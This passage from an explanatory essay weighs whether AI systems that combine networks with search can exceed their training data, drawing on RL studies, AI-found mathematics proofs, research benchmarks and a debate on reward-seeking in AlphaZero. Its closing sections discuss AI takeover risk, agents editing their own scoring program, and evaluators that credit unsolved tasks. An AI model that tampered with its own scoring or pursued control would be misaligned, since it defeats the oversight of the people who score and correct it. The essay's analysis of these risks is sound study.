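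Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems at small $k$, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. In another comparison, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

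The researchers read one base model's working on 25 very hard school-level problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so the base models were not just guessing. They concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make existing solutions more likely but don't add new ones. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did widen the range of solutions, and they said that better exploration or more interaction with an environment might let reinforcement learning do the same.

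As further evidence, the paper measured how unlikely the words in the trained model's solutions were under the base model, averaged over every word, and found that the solutions looked like ones the base model tends to write. It did this for only two problems, and an average can hide a few very unlikely words. Suppose a solution is 1,000 words long and the base model would readily write all but five, each of which it gives a probability of 1%. Those five words raise the average measure by only about 2%, but they make the whole solution 10 billion times less likely.

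The real differences between a base model and a trained one may be concentrated in a few choices. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites studies in which researchers let the base model write most of a solution and substituted the trained model's choice at a few decision points. This recovered most of the trained model's accuracy. A few unusual choices can therefore greatly affect accuracy even when the rest of the text is ordinary.

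### When training finds something new

Several researchers have replied that the result depends on how the model is trained. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that in an earlier project, ProRL, prolonged training enabled a model to solve some problems that the base model had failed in extensive sampling. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly trained language model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When the model first learned to imitate written solutions, reinforcement learning only sharpened the model. However, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal the crossover that Yue and colleagues observed.

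Another reply is that a new ability can be a new combination of old ones. *Primitives and Paths* describes experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which models that had the separate skills for a task learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. This is plausible because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If a proof needs two unusual steps and the model takes each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it will take both about once in 100 million attempts. Training on easier problems that need only one of the steps might raise each probability to 1 in 10. The model would then produce the full proof about once in 100 attempts, although it could already write both steps before the training.

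The newest studies of released models mostly support Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from. The trained models improved mainly by finishing within the length limit and by more often solving problems the original could sometimes solve. Problems that the original had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only 3.5% of these successes held up under resampling or a close reading. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points at pass@1, but its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

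*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both kinds of result. The researchers trained tiny language models from scratch on a puzzle game, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In the game, a key usually opens a chest, but some chests need a hammer. After the key fails twice, the best choice is to switch to the hammer. The researchers varied how often the training games included this switch.

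None of 90 reinforcement learning runs discovered the switch when at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions showed it. The training even made switching rarer, because the key often worked and kept earning rewards. But when the model trained with the switch in 1 of 232 decisions got four or eight times as much reinforcement learning, 15 of 20 runs learned it. Success depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. When that number was about 35, a run had an even chance of learning to switch.

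In most runs, the model learned to switch tools for either all nine pairs of obstacle and tool or none. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general rule, to try the other tool when the usual one fails, and applied it where it had never been rewarded for switching.

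These models had at most 85 million parameters and played a very simple game, so the number 35 won't carry over to a large language model. But the mechanism is the same as in AlphaZero, where the network learns nothing about a move that the search never visits. Whether training "widens" a model's range therefore depends partly on how long the training runs. A model may need a long run to learn a solution that has a one-in-a-million probability, because a short run won't find it.

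Outside help can supply the first success. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they showed the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions were new to the model, so this doesn't show that a model can get that far by itself.

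The evidence favors a limited version of Yue and colleagues' claim, that short training runs on small and medium-sized models mostly raise the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. This is not evidence that networks only interpolate, because a base model that solves a hard new problem once in 1,000 attempts has still solved it. These studies also do not show what happens in much larger models after much longer training.

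### The unit distance problem

The mathematics of 2026 gives some idea. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. By scaling the grid cleverly, Erdős got

$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $C$. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that this is true of every arrangement.

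In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. With this value, the number of pairs per point grows by about 1% each time the number of points doubles, and these increases compound.

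Erdős's grid is connected to the numbers $a + bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model moved to a richer number system at each step while keeping the scale fixed, then used results from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable systems exist. As The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains, Sawin pointed out that the obvious generalization, using ever larger pieces of one richer system, only leads back to Erdős's bound.

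OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem, or given it a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. It was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. So by OpenAI's account, the search took place in the model's own reasoning, whereas in AlphaEvolve it took place in programs that the models wrote.

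The announcement does not name the model or state how many problems were in the collection, how many attempts the model made at each, or whether it could run code. OpenAI published only an abridged version of the model's reasoning. External mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them wrote a shorter and somewhat more general version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom et al., 2026).

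### Many attempts and one success

The missing numbers matter because, as the writer Erik Hoel argued in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, the success might be "a function of search", meaning that OpenAI may have tried a great many open problems until the model solved one. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 300 problems, it will solve at least one about 95% of the time. Someone who hears only about a solved problem will greatly overestimate the model's ability.

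Hoel also wanted controls, such as attempts by older models on the same problem. The mathematician Xiao Ma soon reproduced the result with GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already public. According to Hoel, Ma told the model that a disproof was known, asked for a few profound ideas, and had it develop one of them. The new model may therefore have been a smaller advance than the announcement implied.

However, Ma's hint was substantial. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians, listed four things a person would have needed to find the construction: serious time spent on the problem, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, the idea of extending his grid to other number systems, and a good knowledge of a specialized branch of number theory. A model that is told the conjecture is false no longer has to make that bet.

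Selection certainly plays a part in producing such results. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success. A mathematical advisory panel that OpenAI set up has asked AI companies to publish information about how they select tasks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

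Hoel's objection is a good reason to doubt estimates of how reliably the model solves hard problems, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the model produced something new. Even if people selected the result from 300 problems, or from thousands of attempts, the model still wrote the proof, and nobody gets a long proof right by luck.

In the same essay, Hoel asked why many more problems weren't being solved if the models were so close. Many more were soon solved, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day in October 2026. A few of the best results could have been picked from a large number of failures, but hundreds are hard to explain by luck.

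### What was new in the proofs

Mathematicians who commented on the unit distance result were impressed by it but saw both old and new elements in it. Its tools had been standard in number theory for decades. According to Philenews' *Η AI νίκησε τον Erdős*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said the basic ideas were in the literature but combining them took real ingenuity. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers called the result a milestone and said he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation.

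Arul Shankar gave the strongest praise, crediting current models with "original ingenious ideas". Bloom was more measured and attributed the success to great patience combined with wide knowledge of technical methods. When asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about discrete geometry, he gave a qualified yes, because it showed that number theory has more to contribute there than they had suspected.

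A sceptic can reasonably call this recombination. But the mathematicians had considered it far-fetched to apply those tools to this problem, so the two were not close by any measure experts were using. If blending can connect class field theory to points on a sheet of paper, then limiting a network to blending "nearby" ideas rules out very little of what it can find.

The result also went against the literature, which for decades had treated Erdős's conjecture as probably true. A model that blended those opinions would presumably have tried to prove it. UA.News reports that OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists widely believed to be true. The hypothesis implies that the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof and a description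 of the new algorithm.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, will lead a group with Ryan Williams to verify and explain the proof. Their explanation should clarify how much of the algorithm comes from known techniques. It may be harder to establish what led the model to search for a disproof, since somebody may have asked it for one.

The Unique Games Conjecture shows how difficult such judgements have become. It implies that, for a family of optimization problems, it is extremely hard to compute approximate answers even slightly better than those the standard methods give. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson wrote the next day that hardly anyone had understood any of the released proofs.

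Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for many years. At first, she found much of the proof unclear and thought it cited a lot of earlier work without explaining why. The proof checker doesn't identify which steps are new, so people will have to work through the proof to see how much of it recombines known ideas.

Models may still be unable to do one kind of mathematics. In The Indian Express's *When machines do math*, a mathematician distinguishes searching within an existing framework from finding a new concept or a radically different way to pose a problem, and considers it an open question whether AI can reliably do the second. The results here don't resolve that question, because they all answered questions that people had already stated precisely.

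### What is left of the premise

The argument against the whole system assumes that the network only interpolates between its training cases. In a reasoning model, "the network" could mean a single pass through the layers or the whole series of passes that produces an answer. A single pass gives probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A long proof takes many thousands of passes, and each takes the text produced so far as input.

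The model's written reasoning does the job of AlphaZero's search tree, by holding partial results that a later pass can build on or abandon. Going from one pass to a finished proof is therefore the same step as going from a network to a system that combines it with search. A limit on one pass may not limit the proof, just as a limit on AlphaZero's first guess doesn't limit the move it finally plays. This applies even if each pass only blends what the model learned from similar cases, a claim the 2026 results don't refute.

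If "the network" instead means the model together with everything it writes, the premise is about something people use, but it is much harder to defend because it has to count the unit distance construction as blending. "Blending" can be defined that broadly, but then the premise no longer supports the conclusion that networks can't produce strategies beyond their training data.

The sceptics' best remaining evidence is the research on reinforcement learning, which shows a limit on what a model can learn from its own attempts. A model can't learn from a success it never has, and solutions it almost never writes may remain out of reach for any practical amount of training. This limit on exploration and compute also applies to AlphaZero. Some strategies would take a lot of compute to find, but the research doesn't identify a class of strategies that no such model can reach.

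A reasoning model carries out the search in the text it generates, so it no longer helps much to ask whether the network or the search deserves the credit. But the model's own checks can still be separated from external ones. While it reasons, a model relies on its own fallible judgement of whether an idea is working. In mathematics, a proof checker or a group of mathematicians can catch the mistakes afterwards, and during training an automatic marker can reward only the right answers. The successes in chess and mathematics all had an external check at some stage.

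## Whether success carries over to problems without an exact checker

Most problems outside games, programs and formal proofs have no exact checker. No procedure can determine within seconds whether a theory of dark matter, a military plan or a draft treaty is any good. When feedback is poor, a system's results depend more on what its network proposes and how well the network evaluates those proposals. Search could therefore take a system beyond its network's limits in Go and mathematics but fail to do so in much of science and politics.

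In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam expects AI to become superhuman where software can check answers almost perfectly without waiting for people or the physical world, but he doesn't think this amounts to broad superintelligence. The sociologist of science Harry Collins and Tom Zahavy, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero and the Penrose chess positions, go further and argue that today's models can't make certain kinds of discovery at all.

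### Closed spaces and new language

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries within a closed space, such as a game with fixed rules or a set of clean data. They may even find things there that people never could, because people lack the speed and endurance. He puts much of molecular biology in this category, including predicting how proteins fold. He calls it "hypernormal" science because researchers no longer disagree about what the basic entities are or how they relate, and only have to explore more possibilities.

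Other science requires people to decide what to look for and what counts as a result. Collins's example is BACON, a 1980s AI program whose supporters said it had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON's data already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out which observations to trust before he could find a clean pattern.

Collins thinks computers can't do this because human intelligence belongs to groups, as English belongs to its speakers. Scientists who face an unforeseen problem develop new language for it together, and newcomers learn that language by working with the group. A language model learns from what such groups have already written, so it can sound like a member even though it isn't part of the group.

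This objection is different from the one about interpolation, and experiments and tools don't answer it by themselves. A robot can run a thousand measurements without being part of the community that decides what they mean. But Collins's argument doesn't exclude a system that takes part in that community, and his answer to whether AI can mimic human intelligence is "not yet". An agent that argues with a laboratory's staff about which readings to discard, and sees which of its suggestions they adopt, gets at least some of the immersion he describes.

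The argument also applies better to science than to strategy. A scientific claim becomes established when scientists accept it, whereas many plans work whether or not anybody accepts them. For example, the adversary that beat KataGo didn't need Go players to agree its moves were good. Collins's point is stronger against plans that depend on changing how people talk about an issue, as many political plans do.

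### The leap to new axioms

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) divides reasoning into deduction, which applies a known rule to a case; induction, which infers a rule from many cases; and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. He grants that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that produces new axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory.

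His example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity had almost no known errors, so a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce. Experiments had confirmed one of the theory's assumptions, that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to being pushed, to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which turned by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicted. That is about one 12-millionth of the angle the planet covers in that time, and astronomers had blamed it on an undiscovered planet.

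Einstein began developing general relativity by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity on the way down. He later imagined a physicist in a sealed box accelerating through empty space. Objects released in the box seem to fall to the floor exactly as they would on Earth, and Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity have the same local effects. Zahavy thinks this step required a feeling for the physical world that a model trained on text doesn't have.

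Zahavy concedes that a language model that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the final equations, and might have done so faster than Einstein did. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but discarded them because of a mistaken assumption about weak, unchanging gravitational fields, which delayed them by two years. Zahavy thinks current systems could find such an error by trying different subsets of the assumptions.

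The argument combines two claims, which have different consequences for systems that run experiments. One is that a model needs a sense of the physical world. Zahavy suggests providing this through a simulated environment where the system can act and observe the results, so here he is objecting to text models on their own, not to every system that contains one.

The other claim is that Einstein had no error signal. Experiments wouldn't have helped much, because more pendulum tests in 1907 would only have confirmed Newton's theory again. Zahavy makes the same point about AlphaEvolve, which needs a score that rises as its programs improve.

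But a loop can use signals other than failed predictions. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity, and Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice conflicts of this kind. He replies that finding a contradiction is different from finding the assumption that resolves it. These are different tasks, but a search can do the second if the right assumption is among its candidates and can be recognized. Einstein could recognize the right equations by testing them against Mercury's orbit. In November 1915 he showed that his new equations predicted the anomaly in the orbit, which astronomers had observed decades earlier.

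The remaining part of the claim is that a model might give the right assumption so low a probability that no practical search would reach it. One historical case can't show how low that probability would be for a current model. Training a system on nothing later than 1910, as Hassabis has proposed, would test this much more directly.

A recent experiment tests on a small scale what agents do when the accepted theory is wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes from the write-up in his newsletter. An agent gets a sample of unknown material, a program that simulates how heat moves through it, and the result of one heating experiment. It can design four more experiments and must then estimate the material's properties and predict a measurement it isn't allowed to make. Sometimes the simulator leaves out real physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the sample. At their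 default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled those cases reliably. They had to notice that their theory was wrong and work out what was missing, though physicists already understand all the missing effects.

### AI research with a clear score

Research on AI itself is useful evidence here because its results can be checked less exactly than those in mathematics but more exactly than those in most other science. Researchers can measure how well a trained model performs, but each measurement takes time and money, and the result depends partly on chance.

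In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could discover a training method as good as one that people had developed and recently published, which the models had never seen. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15% of the published method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%.

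The agents could train models and measure the outcome, so the lack of a checker doesn't explain these results. They seem to have lacked a good enough idea, as the interpolation objection would predict. But the agents were compared with a single method that people published because it worked, not with what an average researcher would find on the same budget.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave people and models the same budget. Its eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. The model being tested reads the task and describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single chip and reports the results. The tested model then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats for up to 40 hours of computing. This setup separates the ability to choose experiments from the ability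 to program. The 24 human experts worked under the same arrangement, with at least two on each task, and *TasteVal* used the best attempt on each task for comparison.

The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. On average, the model would take about 17 hours to match the score that the expert reached in 40. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

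Jaffe and Sherburn also classified the methods behind the final submissions:

| Class | What the submission does |
|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe with different settings |
| Composed | Combines existing components in a new way |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one existing component |
| Invented | Includes a component that doesn't exist in the literature |

None of the 540 labelled model submissions was Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. A sceptic could reasonably cite this, although the experts didn't invent anything either: 20% of their submissions were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or these tasks may not need it. The result shows that a system can outperform experts at research by recombining known methods, so the claim that networks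 can only recombine is less reassuring.

### What happens without the score

Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to be easy to check, with scoring that usually took less than ten minutes. They then made a harder version of four tasks by hiding the score and the grading method from the model, but not the fact that its submission would be graded. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts also worked with a visible score, which puts the models at some disadvantage in the comparison.

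This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether success carries over. It suggests that systems do much worse without the score but can still make some progress. In almost every run, the models built their own tests, and better models can apparently build better ones. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to the data it predicted the graders would use. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a held-out part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

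Agents did much worse on problems where even the goal was open. In a study described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked on the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors reviewed the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents had six days and spent less than half of their budget.

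The human reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents dropped them after trying them on low-quality or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, the agents mostly added caveats. The study covers only two papers, and the human reviewers knew they were judging an AI's answer to their own question. But it suggests that a system without a clear score can fail by abandoning good ideas, even when its network can produce them.

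### Judging ideas before testing them

When tests are expensive, someone has to choose which ideas to test. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how scientists rate AI's ideas. It started from 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's central puzzle and background without the authors' own hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses, and the papers' authors rated five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said whether they would adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists took part.

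Ordinary language models tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models differed more from each other and proposed a wider range of hypotheses, which is some evidence that working through a problem takes a model beyond its most typical answer. The study couldn't establish whether the reasoning models' range was wider or narrower than people's.

People rarely propose null hypotheses, which claim that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect, and every model proposed them even less often, including those that could search the web. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because scientists seldom publish negative results and keep much of what they know about failures to themselves. If they are right, this is a good example of what the interpolation objection predicts, which is that models rarely produce what is missing from their training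 data. Instructing a model to consider null hypotheses would easily fill part of the gap, but it would not enable the model to identify which ones are interesting.

The scientists rated the hypotheses without testing them. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they considered those ideas less novel. A search loop that used such ratings as its score would tend to move towards what scientists already believe.

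AI judges are worse substitutes for a test. None of the judges Bao and colleagues tried correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two research proposals in AI safety. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

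Suppose a search system generates 16 proposals and a judge picks one by a knockout tournament. The best proposal has to win four comparisons in a row, which it always would with an exact checker. If the judge is right in 60% of comparisons, the best proposal wins about 13% of tournaments, only about twice as often as a random choice would pick it. If the judge is right in 77%, it wins about 35%.

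Training can improve such judges. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings, and in 69% of pairs of biology hypotheses it correctly predicted which one a scientist would consider more novel. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, improved models' judgement by training them on journals' decisions. But these judges learn what experts approve of, which isn't always what turns out to be true.

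*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to write. The agents found the fields' general directions more easily than the concrete approaches people took. But measuring agreement with human papers creates a related problem, because a good idea that no human had would count as a miss.

### Proteins and the laboratory as a slow checker

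Laboratory tests are slower and less certain than a proof checker, but their results depend on the physical world rather than on anyone's judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, gives an example. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five proteins involved in disease, marked a spot on each, and had it design a small protein that would attach there. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated three-dimensional shapes. Specialized biology models then proposed chemical sequences for those shapes and helped choose which proteins to make.

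The company Onava tested 322 of the resulting proteins in the laboratory. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of them (about 11%) attached to their targets. Eighteen of the successes were for one target and only one was for another. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported higher rates, but such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and what they count as attachment.

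At a success rate of 11%, a batch of 20 designs has about a 90% chance of including at least one that works. So the system doesn't need an exact checker or millions of attempts, because fast, fallible models first reduce the candidates to a number that a laboratory can test. The same tests would be impractical at a much lower success rate. For example, if one design in 100,000 worked, Onava's 322 tests would have had about a 0.3% chance of finding any.

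It is less clear how far these designs were from the training data. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* notes that some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce proteins they have seen. But Infobae reports that the model proposed two sequences for the same new shape that differed in 44 positions, and both showed signs of attaching. In another test, 14 of 107 proteins with new shapes attached. These results are hard to explain by copying alone, but the model could still have combined what it learned from known proteins.

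The experiment doesn't refute Collins, who would probably call it hypernormal science because people chose the targets and decided that attachment would count as success. Attachment doesn't show that any of these proteins would help a patient, and finding out would take years of trials.

### Cost, delay, error and framing

The cases above differ mainly in how much each test costs, how long it takes, how often it is wrong, and who decides what to test. Slow tests limit some kinds of search far more than others. The table shows how long two searches would take, one with independent tests that a laboratory can run 100 at a time, and one in which each test builds on the result of the one before.

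| Time per test | 1,000 independent tests, 100 at a time | 100 tests in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 seconds | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 4 days |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |

More equipment shortens a search whose tests can run at the same time, but not one in which each test depends on the result of the last. AlphaZero and evolutionary program search get much of their strength from long sequences of small improvements, and this strength is the hardest to transfer to sciences where experiments are slow. A model that predicts results well can replace some of the tests, but then the search again depends on the model's accuracy.

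Errors add to the cost, because random variation can hide a real improvement or imitate one. To detect an improvement reliably, a researcher needs about

$$n = 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each version, where $d$ is the size of the improvement and $\sigma$ is the typical variation between identical runs. An improvement as large as the variation takes 16 runs of each version, and one half as large takes 64. With an exact checker, one run is enough. The best human experts in TasteVal measured this variation first and ignored smaller gains, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Repetition doesn't help with a consistent error, however, such as KataGo's misjudgement of rings.

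People still do most of the framing, as they did when they reformulated problems for FunSearch and ShinkaEvolve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But according to a Russian summary of that research, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's staff attributed the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people, though one researcher credited an agent with important ideas. Another was confident that they knew better than the models which ideas deserve attention, but was unsure this would last.

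A system can have large effects even if people keep this role. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an investigation by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using its own AI for research. The estimate covers only abilities that are easy to measure, and METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

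Strategies against people also differ in the feedback they provide. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out almost immediately whether an attempt worked, and can often practise on a copy. An attempt to influence an election produces one noisy result every few years, and a failure may alert opponents. Practising on simulated voters is faster, but the simulation is a learned evaluator and may be wrong about real ones. The interpolation objection is stronger here because the system has to rely on its network's judgement. But its human opponents get the same poor feedback, so the system can win without an exact checker if its judgement is better than theirs.

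## What the capability question settles about an AI's goals

A system with better judgement than its opponents is dangerous only if it aims at something harmful or someone directs it to do harm. The interpolation objection applies only to the claim about capability, one of three in Grace's version of the risk argument.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced systems will pursue goals, and a 50% chance that any such goals will be very bad. Because they think networks only interpolate, they put the chance that such systems could take control at just 5%. Multiplying the three makes the whole argument about 1.3% likely. If they drop the interpolation objection and raise the chance of taking control to 50%, the total rises tenfold, to 12.5%. Even certainty about capability would raise it only to 25%, and going higher would take evidence about goals.

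Deliberate misuse is different because a person supplies the harmful goal and needs only a capable system. If the interpolation claim doesn't apply to systems with search, we lose more reassurance about misuse than about an AI's own goals.

Search loops may also matter to the claim about goals, because a procedure that keeps whatever scores highest looks like it pursues a goal. AlphaZero is the simplest case to argue about.

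### Turner and Branwen on AlphaZero

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks people misunderstand what reward does in reinforcement learning. His 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom for writing that such training typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. Turner argues that reward controls how strongly each attempt changes the network's parameters. In the earlier example, the one success in eight attempts had seven times the effect of any one failure. The network can improve this way without representing the score or aiming for a high one.

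The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this describes only part of the field. Some methods only make successful actions more likely, but others, such as AlphaZero, plan with a model of the environment. Branwen thought it implausible that advanced AI would not plan, so an argument that treats AlphaZero as an exception leaves out the most important case.

Turner denied that AlphaZero was an exception. Its search mostly evaluates positions with a network that learned from past rewards. The combined system might therefore aim at something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces, or something stranger. He would agree with Branwen if the system's decisions came mainly from a search that used the reward itself.

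Branwen answered that tree search converges on the true reward. If the search continues long enough, every line of play reaches the end of the game and a real result, so the network's errors no longer affect the outcome. He described the network as a cache, a store of precomputed answers that saves the search work without changing what it calculates.

He also pointed out that these programs often give up territory in Go to make a win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. Suppose one move leads to a 20-point win 90% of the time and a 20-point loss otherwise, while another leads to a half-point win 98% of the time and a half-point loss otherwise. The first has the better average margin, 16 points against about 0.5. But AlphaZero scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1, whatever the margin, so the moves are worth 0.80 and 0.96, and it plays the second. It doesn't treat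 territory as valuable in itself, although having more territory usually goes along with winning.

The system gives up territory when that makes a win more likely, which is good evidence that it isn't just pursuing a crude substitute for victory. This doesn't settle the dispute over interpolation, because the network also learned to predict wins rather than margins, so a search that followed only the network's estimates would give up territory too.

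### Finite search and the meaning of "optimize"

The two can be separated only where the network's estimates are wrong. Suppose that a move's value is the average of $n$ evaluations and that $k$ of them come from finished games, which the rules score exactly. Compared with exact evaluations of the same positions, the average is off by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-k} e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the network's error at each unfinished position. If 40 of 1,600 evaluations come from finished games and the network overrates every other position by 0.5, the average is too high by about 0.49. The search is then following the network's mistake almost completely. If all 1,600 came from finished games, the error would be zero.

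So Branwen is right about unlimited search, and Turner's description fits many finite searches. For instance, when KataGo's network misjudged a ring of stones, its search usually failed to correct the error and KataGo lost, even with ten million simulations per move. Training can correct such errors between games, which supports Branwen's picture of a system that improves towards the reward. But training corrects only the errors the system encounters, and KataGo's games against itself had not taught it to handle those rings.

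The rest of the disagreement is mostly about words, as Turner himself suspected. Someone who walks north with a faulty compass is trying to go north, and is also following the needle. If we know they are trying to go north, we can predict where they would go with a better compass, but we need to know where the needle points to predict where they will end up today. Branwen uses "optimize" to mean pursuing the goal, while Turner uses it to mean following the needle. They could agree on every move AlphaZero would make and still disagree about whether it optimizes reward. For an irreversible decision, it seems more important to know what the search will follow today.

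Neither position implies that AlphaZero would tamper with its score. Its search tree contains only moves in the game, so even a perfect search would find perfect play and nothing about the computer that records who won. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a post about how reinforcement learning might produce reward-seeking, distinguishes whether a system plans ahead from whether it treats the scoring process as part of the world it can change. AlphaZero plans ahead with the scoring fixed, whereas an agent that can open and edit files may find the scoring program among them.

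### A target that people can read and change

An explicit target has a safety advantage because people can inspect and correct it. AlphaZero's designers can read the few lines of code that define a win, and in evolutionary program search, anyone on the team can inspect the evaluator, which is itself a program. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that an evaluator gave credit for unsolved tasks, they corrected it and rescored the programs. Nobody can yet inspect and correct a large network's aims so directly.

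The advantage is smaller when a learned evaluator does most of the scoring. If AlphaZero's designers changed the rule so that the player with less territory won, the search would immediately apply the new rule to finished games, but the value estimates would reflect the old one until the network had retrained. In an agent, the target may be only a sentence in the prompt, which people can read and change, but the agent's behaviour depends on how the model interprets that sentence.

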